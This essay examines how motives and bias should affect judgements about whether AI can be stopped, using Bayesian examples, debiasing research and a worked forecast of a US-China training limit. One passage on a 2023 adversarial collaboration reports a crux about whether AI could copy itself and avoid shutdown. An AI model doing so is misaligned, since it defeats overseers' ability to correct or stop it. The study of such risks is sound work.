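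Other research suggests that people have a general level of worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked about 16 possible concerns, including job losses and plagiarism. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This factor could equally reflect a temperament prone to worry or a general opinion of AI. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same people about dangers unrelated to AI.

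A person's view of science may matter more than their mood. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares attitudes across many countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the most consistent predictor of favourable views of AI. But removing the question about this belief made the statistical model only slightly less accurate. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen supporter of AI above a randomly chosen non-supporter fell by about two percentage points.

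None of these studies asked whether anyone could stop AI, and no study seems to have compared people's temperaments with their answers to that question. A neurotic person might fear AI more and also trust governments less, or might fear it so much that they overrate the chances of a ban. The existing results fit either possibility. A useful study would measure temperament with questions unrelated to AI, and ask separately how dangerous AI is, whether a pause would be good and how likely one is. It would also need nearly 800 people, about five times as many as Coelho and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

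Even a clear result would explain little about any one person's judgement. Suppose researchers found a correlation of 0.2 between gloominess and doubting that a pause will happen, and people's estimates typically differed from the average by about 25 percentage points. Someone gloomier than about five-sixths of the population would then, on average, put the chance of a pause only 5 points lower than someone of average gloominess.

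## When a motive is a reason to discount a verdict

An engineer at an AI company says that nobody can stop AGI. A listener answers that the engineer owns shares in the company and would say that anyway. Written out in full, the listener's argument is:

1. The engineer has a motive for giving this verdict.
2. The motive would have led the engineer to give it whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore the verdict is no evidence that nobody can stop AGI.

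Anyone can make the same argument against a campaigner who says governments can still agree on a pause and whose donors would leave if they stopped believing it.

A motive usually makes a verdict weaker evidence, but not worthless. Finding a motive is usually easy, but showing that it would have produced the verdict regardless of the facts is much harder. Kunda held that people need a seemingly reasonable case for a conclusion they favour, and the facts make such a case easier or harder to build. If governments banned large training runs tomorrow and enforced the ban for ten years, even an engineer with many shares in an AI company would struggle to keep calling AI unstoppable.

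Listeners are often tempted to go further and conclude that the verdict is false, but nothing in the argument supports that.

### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows she would otherwise lose an election. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign contributions, people might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right.

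Klement thinks textbooks are too quick to treat every judgement of a belief by its origin as a fallacy. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat a few feet away in daylight, the origin of their belief is an excellent reason to think it true. An unreliable origin is much less informative. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs more often than true ones. Klement sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is anti-reliable.

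In philosophy, a "debunking argument" uses an explanation of why people hold a belief to cast doubt on how well founded it is. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds them in debates on subjects including morality, religion, mathematics, colour and free will. In the best-known kind, a philosopher argues that evolution explains people's moral judgements and that evolution doesn't track moral truth. SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, a university teaching page, calls these the causal premise and the epistemic premise. The listener makes the same two claims about the engineer, that the shares explain the verdict and that owning shares has nothing to do with whether governments can enforce a treaty.

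Almost every belief has some cause unrelated to its truth. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He was later disturbed to notice that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. If every such influence discredited a belief, people would have to give up nearly everything they think.

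Vavova proposes that an influence should lower someone's confidence to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which people read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The researchers then reveal that they had subliminally primed half the participants to misread the data. A participant can't reasonably infer that she was in the unprimed half from her belief that pet therapy works. She has to judge her chance of error without relying on that belief or on the evidence that led her to it.

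This requirement applies to both people in the argument about AI. The engineer can't dismiss the charge of bias by insisting that AI is unstoppable, and the listener can't assume that governments could stop AI and then infer that only money could explain such an obvious mistake. The listener needs separate evidence of bias, such as the engineer changing their views soon after receiving the shares.

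### Neutral and interested experts

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a motive. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI cannot be stopped. A neutral expert says "it cannot be stopped" with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the listener should raise the estimate to 80% after hearing the expert say it.

An expert who would benefit if people believed AI was unstoppable might say that it is with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.3, so a listener who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should move to 56%.

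| Expert's statement | Probability if AI cannot be stopped | Probability if it can | Listener's new estimate that it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "It cannot be stopped" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Interested: "It cannot be stopped" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Neutral: "It can be stopped" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Interested: "It can be stopped" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

The interested expert's convenient statement is weak evidence for what the expert said. It would be no evidence only if the expert were equally likely to say it whether or not it was true. For example, if the motive were so strong that the probability was 0.9 in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 50%.

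An expert's claim that AI is unstoppable would push the listener's estimate below 50% only if the expert were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. This could happen if a company campaigned on the claim only when a ban looked likely to pass, because it would have little reason to spend money opposing a hopeless bill. To draw that conclusion, a listener would need evidence about the timing of the company's statements as well as its motive.

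A listener who thought the expert was neutral, and then learned about the shares, should go from 80% back to 56%. The listener is correcting most of an earlier mistake, although such a large drop can feel like discovering evidence against the verdict. Yeo points out in *A Bayesian analysis of debunking arguments in ethics* that debunking arguments affect only some people's confidence. In this example, someone who had never relied on the expert's word would have nothing to correct.

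Agreement among many experts with a stake in the answer can also mislead. If ten of them independently called AI unstoppable, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 12, and the listener should become more than 92% confident that they were right. But if they all worked for one company and had picked up the view from each other, their ten statements might be little stronger as evidence than a single statement.

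Klement's work suggests a fair reply to people who cite agreement among AI builders as evidence that AI is unstoppable. They might argue that the builders' knowledge of the field best explains why most of them believe this. This is itself an argument from the origin of a belief to its truth, so a critic who offers a rival explanation, such as pay or pressure from colleagues, commits no fallacy. If the rival explanation is better, the appeal to the builders' agreement fails, though AI might still be unstoppable.

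### Arguments that others can check

All these calculations concern testimony, where listeners have only the expert's word. A motive matters there because it changes how reliable the source is. People often have to rely on judgements they can't check, and *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose recommended moves people trust because they understand how the program searches, although they can't repeat the search.

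An argument is different because other people can check it. Suppose the engineer says that better algorithms will soon let a small group build AGI with a few hundred chips, which inspectors could never find. Others can investigate how quickly algorithms are improving and how well inspectors can find chips. The argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows, and the engineer's shares affect neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within legal limits. The studies may be correct even though they serve the owners' interests.

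The contrast is less sharp in practice because few people can check every part of an argument about AI. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) says that the psychological origins of religious belief would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but that there isn't. There is no incontrovertible evidence about whether anyone can stop AI either.

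The philosopher Alex Worsnip gives another reason to consider motives even when someone has offered an argument. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, he observes that motivated reasoners often produce sophisticated arguments with no obvious error. They may give one consideration too much weight, and nobody can say exactly how much it deserves. Disputes can also rest on basic values, which are hard to prove wrong.

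Readers also depend on an author's honesty and judgement about what to leave out. Suppose there have been 20 comparable attempts to restrain a technology, of which ten worked and ten failed, and an essay describes six failures. If the author had picked the six at random, the chance of getting only failures would be about 1 in 185, so readers could reasonably infer that most attempts fail. If the author went looking for failures, the same six cases would be almost no evidence that most attempts fail, even if every detail was accurate. The Mechanize founders chose their own historical examples, and so does a campaigner who lists successful treaties, so in both cases the motive is a reason to look for the missing cases.

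Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, thinks people usually intend an accusation of bias as a warning to examine an argument very carefully. In 2005 the Canadian climate scientist Howard Barker showed an audience a slide stating that people "with much to lose" backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what he wanted them to conclude, he said that the critics weren't motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later emailed him to suggest that such a remark is normally just a warning, and Barker agreed enthusiastically. Hitchcock concludes that real accusations of bias are not fallacies, because people don't use them as proof that a position is wrong. But Barker's first answer went further than a warning, and he accepted the milder meaning only after Hitchcock proposed it.

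### Statements against interest

An interested expert's statement that AI *can* be stopped is much stronger evidence than the same expert's convenient statement that it can't. With the figures above, the expert says AI can be stopped with probability 0.3 if that is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 3, compared with only 1.3 for the convenient statement, so a listener who started at 50% should now give 75% to the view that AI can be stopped.

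The neutral expert's verdict is still slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 4. A motive can suppress true statements as well as false ones, so an admission against interest is not always better evidence than a disinterested opinion. Here, the motive halves the chance of wrongly saying that AI can be stopped, from 0.2 to 0.1, but cuts the chance of rightly saying so from 0.8 to 0.3. If the motive made the expert so careful about unwelcome conclusions that the chance of a false admission fell to 0.02, while the chance of a true one stayed at 0.3, the ratio would be 15 and the listener should be 94% confident that AI can be stopped. Dawson and colleagues' card experiment, in which people tested threatening claims more rigorously, suggests that motives sometimes have this effect.

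Both sides of the AI debate have made statements that seem to go against their interests. Anthropic's Drake Thomas signed the letter about pacing AI, and MIRI, which depends on donations, expressed doubts about its own policy work. Each statement deserves more weight than it would if it had come from the other side.

Listeners can misjudge what a speaker stands to gain. The head of an AI company who says that governments could enforce a pause seems to be risking the company's profits. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause that holds back the leader, and the leader might welcome one that keeps rivals from catching up. An executive who wants people to think a pause is feasible might say so with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. A listener who started at 50% and mistook this for a statement against interest would put the probability that a pause is feasible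 at 75%, when the evidence supported only 56%.

The motive may also be social. An employee who resigns to campaign for a pause gives up a salary, but may gain an audience and the admiration of friends. If so, someone who considers only the lost salary will give the employee's verdict too much weight.

Journalists make this problem worse because they look for insiders who disagree with their employers. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with the same probabilities as the interested expert. About 300 would say that AI can be stopped if that were true, and about 100 would say so if it were false. A reporter could find one to quote in either case, so readers learn almost nothing from a single quotation. They would learn far more from the proportion of employees who held that view.

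### Do everyone's motives cancel out?

People sometimes reply that everyone has motives, so the motives cancel out and only the arguments matter. This is a fair answer to someone who applies suspicion selectively. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) raises a similar difficulty in ethics, where philosophers who use evolution to undermine particular moral views face a parallel argument that would undermine evaluative beliefs in general. Likewise, a campaigner who says that any motive discredits a verdict must also discount the campaign's own verdict.

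Even if everyone were equally biased, that would not be a reason to take everyone at their word. Worsnip gives the example of US Supreme Court justices whose readings of the law keep matching their politics. If this happens to both conservatives and liberals, he argues, both are more likely to be reasoning from what they want. Listeners should therefore trust both less.

Motives cancel exactly only when they distort people's statements equally. Suppose the interested engineer says that AI cannot be stopped, and this statement has a likelihood ratio of 9/7. A campaigner with a weaker motive says that it can. She would say so with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, a ratio of 2. Dividing 2 by 9/7 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 that AI can be stopped, or 61%. If the campaigner had the stronger motive and the engineer the weaker one, the listener should give 61% to the view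 that it cannot. Treating the two as equally suspect would leave the listener at 50% in both cases.

In Vavova's experiment, participants who learn that they had a 50% chance of being primed have much more reason to doubt themselves than people who know only that anyone might have been primed at some time without knowing it. She adds that a 70% chance should worry them more than a 30% chance. Similarly, knowing that everyone has motives doesn't help us tell who is more likely to be wrong.

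The distortion is hard to measure. The size of a financial stake is a poor guide, since Moore and colleagues' agents favoured their clients even on a flat fee. In the dispute over Mechanize and MIRI, people couldn't agree whether a possible fortune was a stronger incentive than a secure salary. Many people who fear AI also love technology and would be delighted to learn that it was safe to build, so they have motives for believing either side. Little's equivalence proof also means that an observer's reactions to news cannot show how large the distortion is.

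The calculation is still useful when the size of a motive is uncertain. If the engineer's chance of wrongly calling AI unstoppable could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and the chance of rightly doing so is 0.9, the listener's new estimate should be between 69% and 50%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 80% that a neutral expert's word would justify. People's guesses about where in the range to settle may also be biased. For example, a campaigner will probably find a rival's shareholdings more suspicious than a colleague's friendships.

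### Making the charge in public

It can be reasonable to discount someone's verdict privately and still be wrong to accuse them publicly. Philosophers use "psychologizing" to mean explaining another person's belief by a cause such as upbringing or self-interest, rather than by their sincere reasons. Flowerree argues in *When to Psychologize?* that this carries a significant risk of wronging people, so we should do it only when we are in a position to know that the other person is in bad faith. By that standard, knowing where someone works would hardly ever justify it.

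Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, is also wary of such explanations. Overcoming Bias' *The Debunking of Debunking* summarises his reasons: the explanations normally humiliate people, are too easy to offer without enough evidence, may serve no worthy goal, and can be an inefficient way to achieve anything. The quarrel over Mechanize and MIRI gives some support to the last reason, since the commenters spent much of their time comparing salaries. Accusations might even increase bias if they put people in the adversarial mood that Kim induced in his experiments.

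Silence about motives has drawbacks too. *In Defense of Psychologizing* (Worsnip, 2026) argues that letting critics discuss only the arguments largely protects people with polished rationalizations, because their errors are hard to demonstrate. A rule that people may keep a convenient belief as long as the evidence supports it also fails in practice, since motivated reasoners sincerely think the evidence supports theirs. The paper also addresses Flowerree and Smyth's moral objections.

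Silence about motives particularly affects outsiders. People in the AI industry may know who owns shares and who depends on which donor, and can adjust for it. A member of the public who mistakes an engineer with a financial stake for a neutral expert will move to 80% when 56% is justified. Readers will also give too much weight to a campaigner's view if newspapers quote the campaigner as an independent expert on treaties.

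Shields (2026) proposes that people should question the motives of those in powerful formal positions by default, and be more hesitant to question anyone else's. Applied to AI, this would expose ministers and company heads to more suspicion than junior engineers or volunteers. This seems reasonable because powerful people's predictions can affect whether governments attempt a treaty at all. But it could favour one side, because the head of a large AI company has far more formal authority than a well-known campaigner, who might have as much influence on public opinion and as strong a motive.

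Readers can get much of the benefit without accusing anyone. They can check whether an engineer owns shares, whereas the claim that the shares caused the verdict is a guess about the engineer's mind. Carlsmith, for example, discloses his employer, so readers can decide how much to discount his views. Hitchcock describes a 2006 letter to a Canadian newspaper in which Alan Herscovici, signing as executive vice-president of the Fur Council of Canada, attacked the actress Brigitte Bardot's record after she had campaigned against seal hunting. Another reader replied sarcastically that nobody would accuse him of defending seal hunting "just to protect the profits of the vanity industry". Hitchcock considers this reply legitimate, but anyone who had read Herscovici's signature already knew about his interest.

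## Ways to correct for one's own motives

A signature like Herscovici's helps readers take a writer's job into account, but people find it harder to allow for the influence of their own jobs, hopes and friendships. Psychologists have tested several remedies, and some work, though mostly on questions much easier than whether anyone can stop AI.

### The bias blind spot

In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. They described several biases to Stanford students, who on average thought themselves less prone than the typical American. In another study, students rated their own personal qualities and then read that most people overrate themselves on such questions. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said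 they had been too modest.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler later found a likely cause. People judge whether others are biased by looking at their behaviour, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts. Biases mostly work outside awareness, so they find nothing and take this as a sign that they are being fair. An AI engineer who sincerely asks whether her shares have influenced her judgement will probably find only her arguments, as will a campaigner who asks the same about his donors.

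In one of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, people who had read about unconscious influences on thought stopped claiming to be less biased than others. But admitting to a bias doesn't remove it. Better-supported remedies give people something to do instead of asking them to look for bias in their own minds.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested one such remedy in two experiments with 150 people. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People given no special instructions thought the study they agreed with was better, and came away with stronger views. The researchers told another group to be as objective and unbiased as a judge, which made no difference. They told a third group to ask themselves at each step whether they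 would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and the bias disappeared in that group.

The same question works for news about AI. Suppose a campaigner is encouraged because 22 countries declared that humans must keep control of AI. She could ask what she would have thought if they had refused. If she would have dismissed a refusal as mere words, she should not give the declaration much weight either.

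The method also helps experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, studied anchoring, a number's influence on people's later estimates. They asked people in the car trade to value a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. Those who first listed arguments against that price were less influenced by it. Writing down the weaknesses of their own legal case helped Babcock's students similarly.

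A long list of counterarguments can backfire, though. In a 2002 experiment on hindsight, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable than those asked for two, presumably because they struggled to reach ten. Someone who believes AI is unstoppable should probably look for two or three good reasons why a treaty could succeed, rather than as many as possible.

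### Accountability and disclosure

Having to justify an opinion often doesn't make people more self-critical. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that people who know their audience's views tend to move towards those views, and that people who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said. Accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain their reasoning to well-informed listeners who care about accuracy and whose own opinions they don't know.

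Public arguments about AI rarely meet these conditions. Campaigners write for supporters and founders write for investors, and most of them announced their conclusions long ago. An observer could come closer to meeting the conditions by promising, before starting a forecast, to explain it to a knowledgeable stranger.

Disclosing an interest helps readers, but it can also lead the person disclosing it to exaggerate more. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, some participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who secretly earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, and those whose guessers knew about this incentive suggested about $24. Guessers who knew discounted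 the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues thought advisers might exaggerate to counter the discount they expected, or might feel freer to mislead people they had warned.

Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that disclosure can help. When advisers could turn down a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it led many to do so. An AI researcher who would have to declare a grant or a block of shares might similarly turn it down. The gift that made Yudkowsky less dependent on his salary was also meant to reduce a conflict of interest. But much of the bias may remain even without a financial stake, as it did for Moore's agents on a flat fee.

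### Keeping score

Forecasters can also write down probabilities and compare them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a hopeful forecaster gives each of ten diplomatic breakthroughs a 50% chance and two of them happen, their average score is 0.25. Someone who gave each a 20% chance would score 0.16. A forecaster who was too gloomy would also score worse.

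In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, volunteers given about an hour's training in handling probabilities scored roughly a tenth better than those without it. However, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in one such competition stayed open for 214 days, and that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from forecasts that look at most two years ahead.

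Good forecasters have also misjudged AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other subjects. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute published the tournament's first accuracy results two months later.

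### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one about AI in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause such a catastrophe by then, mainly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

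For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the danger. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

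| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the medians were still very far apart. The odds implied by the concerned group's median fell from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times. Some of the change had little to do with the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely.

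Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. However, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

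Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new information, but they can't rule out that people simply follow their friends.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased than the superforecasters, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate to 2%. But superforecasters may also have a reputation for caution to protect. The project can't settle which group was more biased. It chose people because they disagreed strongly, and anyone easily persuaded by the other side's arguments had probably changed sides before it began.

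Scientists who have worked with their opponents report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. These scientists could usually test their dispute with an experiment. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), for instance, researchers tested rival theories about political ideology and stubborn beliefs in two studies with 6,181 Americans. Nobody can run such an experiment on whether governments will stop AI.

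The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun tracking opinions over time. In November 2025 it launched a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys about once a month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026 it published the first results from repeating an earlier question to the panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Tracking forecasts requires careful wording, even from specialists. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a question asking panellists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude.

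### Ranges and borrowed opinions

Herd, whose table showed how small biases might add up, recommends stating an estimate as a range, such as 10–30%, because readers tend to forget the doubts attached to a single figure. The range also needs a brief explanation, since "2–4 years" could come from thorough research or a wild guess.

He also recommends stating two estimates, one based on the evidence and arguments a person has examined themselves, and one that also takes into account what other people think. Deferring to experts is often sensible, but when people don't say they are doing it, listeners count the same evidence twice. Suppose Priya has studied arms control and gives a treaty a 75% chance. Tom has no evidence of his own, so he defers to her and says 75% too. A listener who started at 50% and took these for independent opinions would multiply Priya's odds of 3 to 1 by another 3 for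 Tom's opinion and end up at 90%. If Tom had said that his own view was 50% and that he had moved only because of Priya, the listener would have stopped at 75%.

Herd also suggests noticing when one decides to stop thinking, because people tend to stop once they reach a comfortable answer. He thinks politeness helps too, since people who feel attacked look for counterarguments. He calls his suggestions speculative and hasn't tested them.

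### A forecast for the end of 2028

An observer can combine these remedies when judging a single question, such as whether the United States and China will have a verified limit on frontier AI training in force by the end of 2028. Leila, a hypothetical observer, works for a charity that campaigns for a pause. Her estimates below are invented, but the facts she uses are real.

Leila first defines the terms. A limit is a binding cap, in both countries, on the size or capability of the largest training runs. It is verified if each government can check compliance without taking the other's word, and in force if it applies on 31 December 2028. A signed treaty awaiting ratification doesn't count. Such details can change a forecast. In *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the two countries would sign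 such a treaty by 2030. In *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, they gave only a 19% chance that both would be party to one by then. Signing is easier than joining, which may explain the gap, but the first figure also came from just 19 forecasters and was about six months older.

Next she writes down what she hopes for and what she has at stake. She wants the answer to be yes. A high estimate would please her colleagues and donors, and a very low one would make three years of her work look wasted. Her immediate guess is 25%. She then splits the question into political will, verification and time.

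There has been some movement on political will. The US and China agreed in May 2026 to new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, so a deal before then would almost certainly need his support. Leila thinks there is a 30% chance that both governments will decide by the end of 2027 to negotiate a binding limit on training.

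Detailed plans for verification exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. Inspectors would mainly track AI chips. But China is building its own chips, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and to data centres around the world. Leila estimates a 40% chance that negotiations, if they begin, will produce checks that both sides accept.

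The remaining factor is time. From early December 2026, just under 25 months remain. The United States and Russia took about 22 months to get from opening talks on the New START nuclear treaty in 2009 to bringing it into force, and they already had decades of experience with inspections. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Leila gives an agreed limit a 40% chance of taking effect by the deadline. Multiplying the three figures gives 4.8%, far below her first guess.

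Because she hopes AI can still be stopped, she now argues that it can't. None of the agreements reached in 2026 limits training. The September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while officials discussed them, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But he also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips for China that same week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen,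 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Earlier talks have also achieved little. Their most significant result was a joint pledge in November 2024 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Even the treaty plans may be unrealistic. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that a proposal by Miotti's group, ControlAI, misunderstands how a one-party state such as China works. Leila asks herself whether she would have lowered her estimate much if the two countries had never set up their dialogue. She decides she wouldn't have, so she halves her figure for political will to 15%. The result is now 2.4%.

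She then asks an engineer with shares in an AI company to check her work. He makes his own estimate before he sees hers, so that hers doesn't anchor his. He notices that her three steps leave out an emergency deal, in which an AI disaster in 2028 frightens both governments into a rapid halt. He dreads such a halt, which may be why he has thought about it. Leila gives this route a 1% to 2% chance, which brings her total to about 4%. She then tries more pessimistic and more optimistic figures for each part and gets a range of roughly 1% to 12%.

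Leila has waited until now to look at other people's forecasts. *Forecasting AI Futures* shows that by August 2025 the Metaculus estimate for both countries being party to a treaty by 2030 had fallen to 16%. If the chance is the same every month, that means about 8% by the end of 2028. Many treaties that would count on Metaculus, such as one that only monitors AI, would not count for Leila. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, which would take only one government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, the foreign policy experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, but the Council calls it "a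 dim prospect". Leila sees no reason to change her estimate, and records 4% both as her own view and as her view with everything considered.

She also writes down what would change her mind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and she decides beforehand that further friendly words about guardrails won't affect her estimate. If the two governments open talks on limiting training by the end of June 2027, which she thinks has a 10% chance, she will go up to 20%. To be consistent, she must then go down to about 2.2% if they don't, because 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2.2% is about 4%, her current estimate. A hopeful person can easily raise an estimate after every good sign and forget to lower it when nothing happens.

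If no limit is in force at the deadline, Leila's estimate of 4% will get a Brier score of 0.0016, while her first guess of 25% would have got 0.0625. If there is a limit, the scores will be about 0.92 and 0.56. The absence of a limit would be only weak evidence that she was right to lower her estimate, because an event with a 25% chance also fails to happen three times out of four. The likelihood ratio in favour of 4% would be only 0.96/0.75, or 1.28. She will learn more by also scoring many shorter-term questions, such as whether the two governments name negotiators by a given date.

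### What a score can't settle

Leila's forecast is about what governments will do, while arguments about whether AI can be stopped are often about what governments could do. If 2028 ends without a limit, her forecast will get the same score whether a limit was never possible, as Barnett and colleagues could say, or governments had the chance and wasted it, as Miotti could say.

Conditional forecasts get a little closer. Leila's 40% for verification, for example, is a forecast of what will happen if negotiations begin, so she can score it only if they do. Governments that chose to negotiate would probably be unusually willing to accept inspections, so her figure wouldn't show what would happen if public pressure forced reluctant governments to negotiate.

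Corrections can also go too far. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) gave people a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then asked them to judge someone in a seemingly unrelated task. People normally judged the person in line with those traits, but when reminded of the first task they leaned the opposite way, apparently because they were trying to correct for its influence. A campaigner who knows she is hopeful might likewise cut her estimate from 25% to 1% and mistake this for rigour. Herd warns that his essay could make some readers underconfident, and two commenters said that scoring themselves had shown they were already too cautious.

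Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less and were about things like a jar of coins or the price of a car. The 2023 project is the closest test on AI. Its participants barely converged, but that doesn't show whether their forecasts became more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested a full procedure like Leila's. Researchers could recruit AI company employees and pause campaigners, randomly assign half of each group to follow the procedure, and compare their scores with the other half's on AI policy questions that will be settled within a year.
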